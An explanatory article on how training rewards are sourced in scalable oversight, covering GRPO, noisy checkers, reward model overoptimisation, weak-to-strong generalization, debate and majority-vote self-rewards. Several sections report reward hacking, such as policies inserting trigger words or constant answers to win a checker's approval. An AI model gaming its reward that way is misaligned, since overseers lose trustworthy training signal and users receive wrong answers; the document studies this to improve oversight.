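# Choosing the reference signal for reward in scalable oversight training

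## What stands in for the right answer in training

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its answers. The model, called the policy, writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer receives a numerical score called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers of large language models use this method late in training, once a model can already write fluently, to improve its reasoning and shape how it responds to people.

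Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Answers with a positive advantage become more probable. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group. The update contains no term for whether an answer is true. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, note that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's "incentives" to mean only that the training signal raises the probability of a behaviour, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

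A program can score an answer to a competition maths problem by comparing it with a key, but many tasks have no key. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, list summaries of long documents or of a coding agent's logs, open-ended research, and trade-offs between values. To check a long summary, someone has to read the whole source. Someone may have to carry out a research plan to find out whether it works, and informed people can disagree about the right answer to a value trade-off. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in an accompanying blog post of the same title, add that a single attempt at an agent task can run to millions of tokens, far too long for people to judge quickly. Even code is only partly checkable, because a test suite does not measure whether anyone will be able to maintain the program. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong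 Generalization*, imagine a future assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code, and doubt that people could reliably say whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run.

### The vocabulary

The *reference signal* is the verdict on an output that a training run converts into a numerical reward. Researchers also call it the reward signal, the supervision signal or the reward label. It may or may not match the *ground truth*, which is the correct verdict on that output.

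Two related terms also use the word "reference". A *reference answer* is an entry in an answer key. When a run has one, comparing the policy's answer with it can supply the reference signal. A *reference model* is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. To limit drift, many runs penalise the policy for moving too far from that copy, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same outputs. The reference model is not used to judge whether an answer is right.

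The main families of training take their names from the source of the signal:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate outputs. Usually a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences and then scores the policy.
- In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model gives the verdicts.
- In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the output against a reference answer or a set of tests.

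A *judge* is the human or model whose verdict becomes the reward, and a *frozen* judge receives no updates while the policy trains. The *proposer* gives the answer under judgement. A *critic* assesses or attacks that answer before the judge decides. In *consultancy*, one adviser argues to the judge for an answer and nobody opposes it; who picks the answer varies. In *debate*, two players argue before the judge, and each earns reward for winning the verdict. The case for debate depends on the critic being about as capable as the proposer, and so able to point out flaws the judge would have missed. All of these belong to *scalable oversight*, the search for methods by which a weaker overseer can supervise a more capable model.

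### How a wrong verdict becomes reward

Suppose a judge accepts correct answers at rate $t$ and wrong answers at rate $f$, and gives a reward of 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. Correct answers then receive $t$ on average and wrong ones $f$. The gap between them, $t-f$, is called Youden's index. GRPO subtracts the same group average from both, which leaves the gap unchanged, then divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$, which makes the gap $(t-f)/\sigma$.

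Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this gap does over a whole training run. If $p$ is the share of the policy's answers that are wrong and $\eta$ the learning rate, their simplified model gives

$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{t-f}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2 .$$

The outcome of training depends on the sign of $t-f$. When $t$ exceeds $f$, even slightly, wrong answers shrink towards nothing, and a noisier judge only slows this. When the two rates are equal, the policy drifts without direction. When $f$ exceeds $t$, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on Python tasks with artificially corrupted verdicts, and accuracy on held-out problems switched from rising to falling at the predicted boundary, $t=f$.

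Models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which the experimenters flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, which leaves $t-f$ at only about 0.2. The model still climbed from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when the experimenters flipped 30% of the rewards, although the formula predicts slow learning at that rate. Random errors can also lower the final accuracy when training has a fixed budget or a KL penalty. Trainers who know the error rates can compensate for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derived one correction that needs both rates and another that needs only the rate at which the checker rejects correct answers.

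All of this assumes that the judge's chance of error depends only on whether the answer is correct. A judge swayed by a confident tone breaks this assumption because it errs more on confident answers, and a policy can learn to write confidently. A wrong answer that the judge accepts earns the same advantage as a right one, so training reinforces whatever got it accepted, and $f$ rises. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the two rates may drift, in which case their equation gives only the direction of learning at each moment.

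Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors by planting them in a perfect checker. They trained one Qwen and one OLMo model to add and subtract long decimals. Randomly flipping the checker's verdicts only delayed learning. When the checker accepted near misses as well as correct answers, its false-positive rate was close to 1 by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned full reward, so the reward no longer distinguished good answers from bad, and accuracy stalled below the level reached with the error-free checker.

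Other checkers in the same study accepted any answer that contained a certain word, and their effect on accuracy depended on what the model wrote along with that word. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly put it in front of sound arithmetic, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for clean training (Gupta and Joshi). When the word was "python", the model began writing code it could not run, followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

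The checker's initial error rate was a poor guide to how training would end. When Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept near misses on only one side of the true value instead of both, it made fewer mistakes at first, but training ended worse because the reward now pulled the model steadily towards over- or underestimates. Wrong rejections did far less damage. When one checker rejected every correct answer written in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. The study used simple sums and errors planted by hand, so it shows that these outcomes can happen but provides little evidence of how often real judges produce them.

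*Reward hacking* means raising the reward by exploiting errors in the reference signal instead of giving better answers. It is also called *judge hacking* when the errors are a judge's, and both proposers and critics can do it.

### One hundred answers

In a hypothetical example, a policy writes 100 answers, 60 of them correct. Early in training, the judge accepts 54 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones. Later, the policy is no better at the task, but it has learned a writing style that leads the judge to accept 30 of its 40 wrong answers.

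| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (true positives, TP) | 54 | 54 |
| Correct answers rejected (false negatives, FN) | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong answers accepted (false positives, FP) | 10 | 30 |
| Wrong answers rejected (true negatives, TN) | 30 | 10 |
| Accuracy of the policy | 60% | 60% |
| Average reward | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Share of verdicts that are right | 84% | 64% |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.66 | 0.20 |

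Someone who watches only the reward sees a successful run. The last row shows the trouble. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) scores how well the verdicts track the truth, from −1 for a judge that is always wrong to 1 for one that is always right:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FN)(FP+TN)(TP+FP)(FN+TN)}}$$

For the early column this is $(54\cdot30-10\cdot6)/\sqrt{60\cdot40\cdot64\cdot36}\approx0.66$, and for the later one $(54\cdot10-30\cdot6)/\sqrt{60\cdot40\cdot84\cdot16}\approx0.20$.

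The shift from the first column to the second can happen without the policy planning it. If the 100 early answers form one GRPO group, every accepted answer has an advantage of $(1-0.64)/0.48=0.75$, and every rejected one $-1.33$. Training therefore reinforces the ten accepted wrong answers as strongly as the 54 accepted correct ones, while the 30 rejected wrong answers become rarer. In this example $t$ stays at 0.9 while $f$ rises from 0.25 to 0.75. The average advantage of correct over wrong answers, $(t-f)/\sigma$, drops from 1.35 to 0.41, so training favours correct answers less than a third as strongly as before.

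MCC has an advantage over the share of right verdicts, which can be high even for a judge that provides no information. For example, a judge that accepts every answer is right 90% of the time if 90% of the answers are correct. MCC is also closely related to Youden's index, $t-f$. If $a$ is the policy's accuracy and $q$ is the average reward, MCC equals $(t-f)\sqrt{a(1-a)/(q(1-q))}$, so the two always have the same sign.

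By the same identity, a judge's MCC can fall as the policy becomes more accurate, even without reward hacking. If the judge's $t$ and $f$ stayed at 0.9 and 0.25 while the policy's accuracy rose from 60% to 90%, its MCC would fall from 0.66 to about 0.53. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking operationally as a fall in the judge's MCC during training. Such a fall is strong evidence of hacking when accuracy is flat or falling too, and weaker evidence when accuracy is rising.

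### Overoptimisation of reward models

Researchers first measured this pattern closely in RLHF, where the fallible judge is a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) could not afford enough human labels to trace the curves, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of answers instead. They trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised a policy against a proxy. The proxy's score kept rising during optimisation, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

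Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed $R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimised one. Under best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes N answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, it followed $R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$, which peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and then declines. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so Gao and colleagues could predict the peak score. Adding a KL penalty against the starting policy did not raise the gold score at a given $d$. It acted like early stopping, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

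Later work extended this result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of preference data. In their analysis, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the permitted divergence. The safe distance grows only with the logarithm of the data, so more labels of the same kind help slowly. Taken at face value, doubling the achievable gain means raising $M$ to its fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

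### Tests with hidden answers

Gao and colleagues could see the gold score fall because they had the gold model. In a real run on a task without known answers, researchers would see only the rising score from the substitute signal. Most experiments on scalable oversight avoid this problem by choosing tasks with known answers and keeping those answers out of training. The policy learns from the substitute signal alone, and the researchers then use the answers to check what it learned.

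The result then needs a scale. Burns and colleagues compared their method with a floor, the score of the weak model that supplied the labels, and with a ceiling, the score of the strong model trained on ground truth. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the share of that distance which the method covers:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{method}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

If the floor is 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the method scores 70%, the PGR is 0.5. When judges supply the reward, the ceiling is normally an RLVR run, but the floor can vary. In the Google DeepMind debate run by Kenton and colleagues, the floor is the same policy trained on the judge's verdicts without a critic, which is harder to beat than an untrained model. PGRs measured from different floors are not comparable. The ratio also becomes unstable when the floor and ceiling are close. If they are four points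 apart, a one-point error in the method's score changes the PGR by 0.25.

Researchers can still see the answers they hide from the training algorithm. Burns and colleagues say they checked results against ground truth many times while refining their methods, which nobody could do on a real task where the answers are unknown. As a safeguard, they held back their largest model and about half of their language tasks. A ceiling set by final answers also gives full marks to a correct result reached by bad reasoning. Relying on known answers favours mathematics, and Kenton and colleagues warn that where there is no objective answer to judge against, a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

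Papers that share this design can measure success differently. Some measure the accuracy of the judge's verdicts, often on a fixed set of answers with no training. Others measure the accuracy of the trained policy, which is what a user would get. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, for example, keep only the proposer's first answer at deployment and discard the critic and the rest of the debate. More accurate verdicts do not always produce better policies. Gupta and Joshi cite an answer checker that was far more accurate than a standard rule-based one but added only 0.8 points when it supplied the reward. They also cite a checklist judge that scored below specialised reward models on a benchmark of verdicts but trained better policies.

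Whether the gain lasts also has to be measured separately. A researcher with an answer key can report accuracy at the checkpoint where it peaked. Without a key, as Kenton and colleagues point out, nobody can tell which checkpoint was best, so the developer has to rely on training settling at a good policy and staying there.

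## Labels written by a weaker model

When there is no answer key, another model can write the labels. The relevant case for scalable oversight is a labeller weaker than the model it supervises, because people may one day be in that position. In December 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published the founding experiments, in which they trained strong models on labels from weak ones. The strong models usually became more accurate than their labellers, an effect the researchers named *weak-to-strong generalization*.

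The method was fine-tuning, in which a model already pretrained on general text trains further on a narrower set of examples, each with a fixed label that the model learns to predict. Reinforcement learning, in which a policy writes answers for a judge to score, fails in different ways.

### The 2023 experiments

Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half and fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on the true labels of the first half. The supervisor then labelled the second half, and a larger model, the student, trained on those labels. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

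The student's first task was to answer yes-or-no questions adapted from 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The second was to find the best next move in chess puzzles. The third was reward modelling for ChatGPT, which meant predicting which of two replies a human rater had preferred. The table gives the performance gap recovered (PGR), where the gap is between the supervisor's score and that of a student trained on true labels.

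| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | An added "confidence loss": from about 25% to nearly 80% across the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | A chain of intermediate models, each labelling data for the next |
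| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Fine-tuning on the dialogues first, without preference labels: 10 to 20 points more |

None of the remedies worked in every setting. The chain of models barely helped on language tasks and did not improve reward modelling. In chess, students with much weaker supervisors sometimes played worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

Reward modelling, the task closest to reinforcement learning, gave the poorest results. Burns and colleagues measured how well their student models predicted human preferences, but did not train a policy against these models to test whether they would stay accurate under optimisation.

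These results are from 2023, and developers have long since surpassed the models tested. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, repeated the language experiment with small open models, using the confidence loss on 12 supervisor-student pairs and 15 of the datasets. On average, the supervisors scored 79.2%, the students 82.5% and the ceiling models 86.3%, for a PGR of about 46%.

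### Drawing on pretraining or copying the supervisor

A student can be more accurate than its labels because of what it learned in pretraining. It may already be able to tell a favourable review from a hostile one, and that distinction fits most of the labels. If the student learns to answer using that distinction, it will answer correctly even where the supervisor made a mistake. But the student can also learn to predict the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes, which is what plain fine-tuning directly trains it to do. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, plain fine-tuning should produce a perfect imitation of the supervisor and a PGR of zero.

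The students showed clear signs of copying their supervisors. They often agreed with their supervisor on more test questions than it had answered correctly, so they must have repeated some of its errors. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the true peak would have added about 15 points of PGR on the language tasks and about 5 on reward modelling, but finding that peak requires the correct labels.

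The confidence loss works against copying by giving the student's own answer some weight. If $f(x)$ is the student's probability for "yes", $f_w(x)$ the supervisor's, and $\hat f(x)$ the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1, then the student minimises

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f,f_w)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f,\hat f),$$

where CE, the cross-entropy, measures how far a prediction is from its target. This is the same as training on a blended target, $(1-\alpha)f_w+\alpha\hat f$. For the largest students, $\alpha$ climbed from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. By then, if the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and the student leans towards "yes", the target is $0.25\times0.2+0.75=0.8$. The student has overruled its label.

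This helps only if the student is right more often than the supervisor when they disagree. It helped most when the gap between supervisor and student was large, and it slightly hurt the smaller students. The method also requires knowing roughly how often "yes" is correct, because it adjusts the rounding threshold so that half of each batch rounds to "yes". Burns and colleagues consider this balancing practical only for tasks with a few possible answers, which rules out most of what a language model writes.

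A student is much more likely to copy its supervisor's errors when they are predictable. Burns and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers that took a language model's internal features as input. When the supervisor received only some of the features and the student received all of them, the student could reproduce every mistake, and it barely improved on its labels. When they instead flipped true labels at random until the labels were just as inaccurate, the student was far more accurate than the labels because the errors had no pattern to learn.

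In a second test, every prompt included a sentence giving the supervisor's verdict, which made copying trivial. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence loss and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with it.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to human supervisors. Their students had never trained to predict small language models, whereas future models will have trained on enormous amounts of human writing and may be able to predict human mistakes easily. They also suspect that the students' ability on these tasks was too easy to draw out, since the pretraining text probably contained similar questions with good answers. In a small test of this second concern, they used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to label pictures for networks that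 had never trained on any labels. The better of the two students reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 56.6% for AlexNet and 74.9% for training on true labels.

Later theory also suggests that the length of training matters. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error. They imply that the weak model must be accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and that the student must not train for too long. Hase's lecture *Scalable Reward Learning* summarises a 2025 analysis of simple two-layer networks by Medvedev and co-authors. A wide student network can outperform a narrow teacher because it learns the real pattern before the teacher's noise, so stopping early is essential. On this account, some of the gain comes from the order in which a network learns, and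 the student need not have known the answer beforehand.

### Errors that models share

Supervisor and student may also be wrong about the same things. Goel and colleagues built a measure of this called CAPA, which has the form

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree on multiple-choice questions, weighted by the probability each gives to every option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two models with the same accuracies but independent errors. Without this correction, any two very accurate models would score as similar because both are usually right. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than chance predicts, and higher values mean their mistakes overlap more.

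Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models on a public leaderboard with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More capable models made more similar errors. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions. The sample includes only models available by early 2025, so it does not show whether the trend has continued.

Shared errors harm training more than the same number of independent ones. If three labellers are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time when they all miss the same questions.

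The same thing happens with a judge. Suppose a policy and a judge each answer 20% of a set of yes-or-no questions wrong, and the judge accepts any answer that matches its own. Then 80% of the judge's verdicts are right, whether or not the two miss the same questions. If their errors are independent, the judge accepts 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, so $t-f$ is 0.6 and the policy can learn. If they miss the same questions, the judge accepts every answer, so $t-f$ is zero and the policy learns nothing.

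Goel and colleagues found milder forms of both effects. They asked nine models to mark free-text answers from 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for each model's real accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. One Qwen judge scored a smaller Qwen model at 71% and a Llama model at 67%, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

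In the weak-to-strong experiments, student models gained less on tasks where they resembled their supervisor more closely. The correlation was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between the two models. Much of the raw correlation therefore reflects that difference.

Goel and colleagues also looked at the questions that the ceiling model got wrong and the supervisor got right. The weakly supervised student answered 42.2% of these correctly, which they attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Some of this may be ordinary variation between two training runs, since a model can get a yes-or-no question right by chance. Where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model right, the student scored 71.9%, so its correct answers still seem to come mostly from pretraining.

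All of this evidence is correlational, as Goel and colleagues say. Showing that similarity causes the losses would require making a model less similar without making it less capable, and nobody has a good way to do that.

### Helping the labeller before it labels

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tried to improve the labels rather than teach the student to resist bad ones. In their method, strong models debate each sample, and the weak model reads the arguments as context while it trains on true labels. The weak model then labels new data, and the strong model trains on those labels as usual. Lang and colleagues report that debate helps a weak model extract trustworthy information from an untrustworthy strong one, and that their method improves results on the language benchmarks from Burns and colleagues. An ensemble of weak models made better use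 of the debaters' long arguments than a single one did, and gave more robust labels.

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes an earlier version of the idea. One model defends each answer to a science question and another attacks it over several rounds, then the weak labeller reads the final explanation from each side. In a related method from *Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Li, 2025), the strong model draws up small decision trees instead of arguments, and the weak model picks from them.

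The weak model still makes the final decision in all three methods, but the strong model now influences its own training labels. If both debaters miss the same error, the label will probably contain it. Lang and colleagues also tested debate on the benchmarks where plain weak labels already did fairly well, so their result doesn't show whether debate would make weak labels work for reward modelling. There is some evidence from reinforcement learning that weaker judges have more to gain from debate. When Kenton and colleagues deliberately weakened a frozen judge, an extra round of debate improved the policy.

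### A few trusted labels or many weak ones

A developer with a limited budget could also use fewer, better labels. The cheapest way to do this is to discard the doubtful ones. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of labels in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy, but stopped helping at 70% to 80%.

Filtering out wrong labels tends to remove hard questions too. Shi, Chen and colleagues, in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), found that this can leave the student weak on hard questions. They improved the questions as well as the labels. In their best results, some of their models recovered the whole gap on two mathematics benchmarks.

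People could also label only the easy questions, which they can answer reliably, and hope that the student learns to answer the hard ones too. Hase reports in a lecture that a Llama 2 model trained this way usually got 70% to 100% of the benefit of training on hard questions, on subjects from primary-school science to university level. In chess, however, Burns and colleagues found that models trained on easy puzzles with correct solutions did no better on hard puzzles than they had without the training.

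*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of expert and weak supervision. Unlike the studies above, it used reinforcement learning. In one set of runs, Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 standing in for the human expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan alignment research experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The weak grader was the same model as the policy, prompted to score the policy's outputs.

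Ye and Benton first had the expert score every output to find the upper limit on performance. This took on the order of 100,000 expert samples and raised the expert's average score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. They then tried several ways of using the weak grader instead.

| Source of the reward | Qwen3-8B, stories | Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grader with the expert's instructions | 8% of the gap | 39% |
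| Weak grader with a rubric based on the expert's grading | Up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| Weak grader fine-tuned on the expert's written grading | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

The floor here is the policy before training, not a weak supervisor's score.

A rubric helped the weaker of the two models a lot but did nothing for Haiku, which already graded as well without one. Fine-tuning the grader worked in both settings, provided the expert explained its grades. When Ye and Benton trained a grader on the same number of outputs with only the scores, the policy began exploiting it within 200 steps after every update. A grader trained on the written comments alone did as well as one trained on the same amount of data with both comments and scores. Having the expert comment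 on the outputs where the weak grader was least consistent, or furthest from the expert, was no better than choosing outputs at random.

With the rubrics, the expert spent most of its time picking the best rubric and checking whether the policy had started to get worse. Even the 8% and 39% in the first row depended on such checks, because Ye and Benton consulted the expert every 50 to 100 steps and took the last checkpoint before the score fell.

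### When the weak score becomes a reward

With both methods, true quality can rise and then fall, but the causes differ. In fine-tuning on fixed labels, the number of wrong labels cannot grow, and pure imitation can at worst make the student as inaccurate as its supervisor. In reinforcement learning, the grader can make more errors as the policy learns what it mistakenly rewards, and the policy can become less accurate than the grader.

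Ye and Benton give an approximate condition for when a weak score still helps. Suppose one training step changes the probability of each output in proportion to its advantage under the weak grader, $A_{\text{weak}}$. The expected change in the expert's score $R_{\text{exp}}$ is then

$$\Delta J\approx\eta\,\mathbb E\big[R_{\text{exp}}\,A_{\text{weak}}\big],$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. So training should help as long as the two graders' scores for the same prompt are positively correlated. With yes-or-no verdicts this comes down to the earlier condition that $t$ exceeds $f$.

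At first, the correlation was positive, even for the unaided weak grader, and the expert's score rose. The correlation then fell as training went on, and the expert's score usually peaked within a few hundred steps. In some later rounds the policy got worse even while the correlation was positive, so the formula is only a rough guide. New rubrics and examples generally failed to restore the correlation to its starting level, and Ye and Benton found it hard to repair a policy once it had gone wrong. They therefore advise checking with the expert often and updating the grader before that happens.

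The grader and the policy were the same model in these runs. Ye and Benton did not test whether a grader from another developer would have lasted longer, though results from Goel and colleagues suggest that it might. They also ran each method only once or twice. Their expert was a language model, Opus, so a policy that had learned to please Opus with bad stories would have counted as a success.

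## The model's own majority answer, and rewards that are wrong on purpose

In Ye and Benton's experiments, one model both wrote the outputs and graded them. A model can also supply its own reward without grading anything. It answers the same question many times, and the training program treats the most common answer as correct. Researchers had already used such votes to choose a final answer, because the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt. In 2025, several groups used the vote as a reference signal for reinforcement learning.

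### How a vote becomes a reward

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) called their version test-time reinforcement learning because it trains on the test questions without using their answers. For each question, the model writes 64 solutions. A program extracts the final answer from each and uses the most common one as the label. It then keeps 32 of the solutions for training and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO uses these rewards to update the model. The next time the question comes up, the model writes new solutions and the program takes a new majority answer, so the label can change during training.

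Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12 and the model writes ten solutions.

| | Majority right | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 12 six times, 10 three times, 8 once | 10 four times, 12 three times, 8, 15 and 20 once each |
| Label | 12 | 10 |
| Average reward | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Advantage of answering 12 | +0.82 | −0.82 |
| Advantage of answering 10 | −1.22 | +1.22 |
| Rewards that are right | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

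In the first case, the vote has the same effect as an answer key. In the second, training makes 10 more likely and 12 less likely, so 10 will probably win the next vote by a wider margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop and tries to break it by checking candidate answers with an external tool. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) shows by derivation that, for a single question, the probability of the answer the model favoured at the start approaches 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

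Collecting more votes does not solve this, because it only identifies the model's most common answer more reliably, even when that answer is wrong. If the correct answer is 12, but the model answers 10 on 40% of its attempts and 12 on 30%, a vote over ten attempts will sometimes pick 12 by luck, while a vote over thousands will almost always pick 10.

### Gains from test-time training

Zuo and colleagues ran their method separately on three mathematics benchmarks and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. AIME 2024 has 30 difficult competition problems, and AMC is an easier competition. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after training.

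| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B came close to the score it reached when Zuo and colleagues trained it on the same questions with the true answers.

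Many of the labels behind these gains were wrong. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's initial majority votes were correct only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the rewards were right. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most of them didn't match the wrong label either, so they correctly received a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and consider it one of the main reasons the method works on hard questions.

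The 92% is weaker support than it sounds. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and ten solutions give 12 once, 10 twice and seven other answers once each. Eight solutions get a reward of 0, correctly for seven of them. But the correct solution has an advantage of −0.5, the same as those seven, while each solution that gives the majority answer, 10, has an advantage of +2. A wrong label never rewards a correct answer, so training on that question alone cannot teach the model to solve it. Any improvement on it has to carry over from questions where the vote was right, or come from some general change in how the model writes.

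Some of what the models learned on one question carried over to others. On AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B finished more than 20 points above the accuracy of its first majority vote, which it could not have exceeded if training had only pushed each question towards its first majority answer. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark also raised its scores on the others. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also reports that training on incorrect majority votes can improve reasoning.

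Zuo and colleagues also had failed runs on AIME 2024. These runs used an unsuitable sampling temperature or batch size, and the model's answers stayed scattered throughout. The gains were smaller on harder questions. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, it gained 45.4 points on the easiest level and 16.8 on the hardest.

### Collapse onto one answer

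Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, applied the same reward to larger sets of training questions and tested the model on other competition problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 solutions per question. When they trained on 12,000 MATH problems or 919 old AIME problems, peak accuracy was about the same as with true answers. When they trained on DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as with true answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the final accuracy of the run with true answers, and then collapsed. The MATH run also collapsed when training continued for more than two passes through the data.

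During the collapse, the reward jumped to its maximum because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. A constant answer always wins the majority vote, so every solution earns the same reward, which leaves no signal to correct the model.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports the same failure, with majority-vote training collapsing on both MATH and a 14,000-problem version of DAPO. In one example, the model reasoned correctly but still put "0" in the answer box. Training was more stable with the paper's remedy, which uses rephrased questions as a second source of labels.

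The single-question theory does not predict that a model will give the same answer to every question, since it could earn full reward by settling on a different answer for each. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes this collapse to all questions sharing the same network, so an update that reinforces an answer to one question also makes that answer slightly more likely for other questions. Removing this shared part of the update prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back. Collapse grew with the size of the training set and with the entropy of the starting model (how spread out its outputs were).

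Dataset size may therefore explain why the test-time runs stayed stable. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the 30 AIME 2024 problems, the model's solutions to nearly every problem came to agree on an answer, and its accuracy stayed high. They suggest that the model had no disagreement left to learn from before it could discover the constant answer, whereas a large dataset keeps supplying new questions on which the solutions disagree. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* also found that small datasets prevent collapse, and that the step at which a model collapses predicts how much it will gain from reinforcement learning.

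The starting model also matters. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compared majority voting with self-certainty, which rewards a model for being confident in the text it generates. In long runs, every model tested failed in some way, except that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B stayed stable on mathematics under majority voting. Under self-certainty, it collapsed after about 200 steps.

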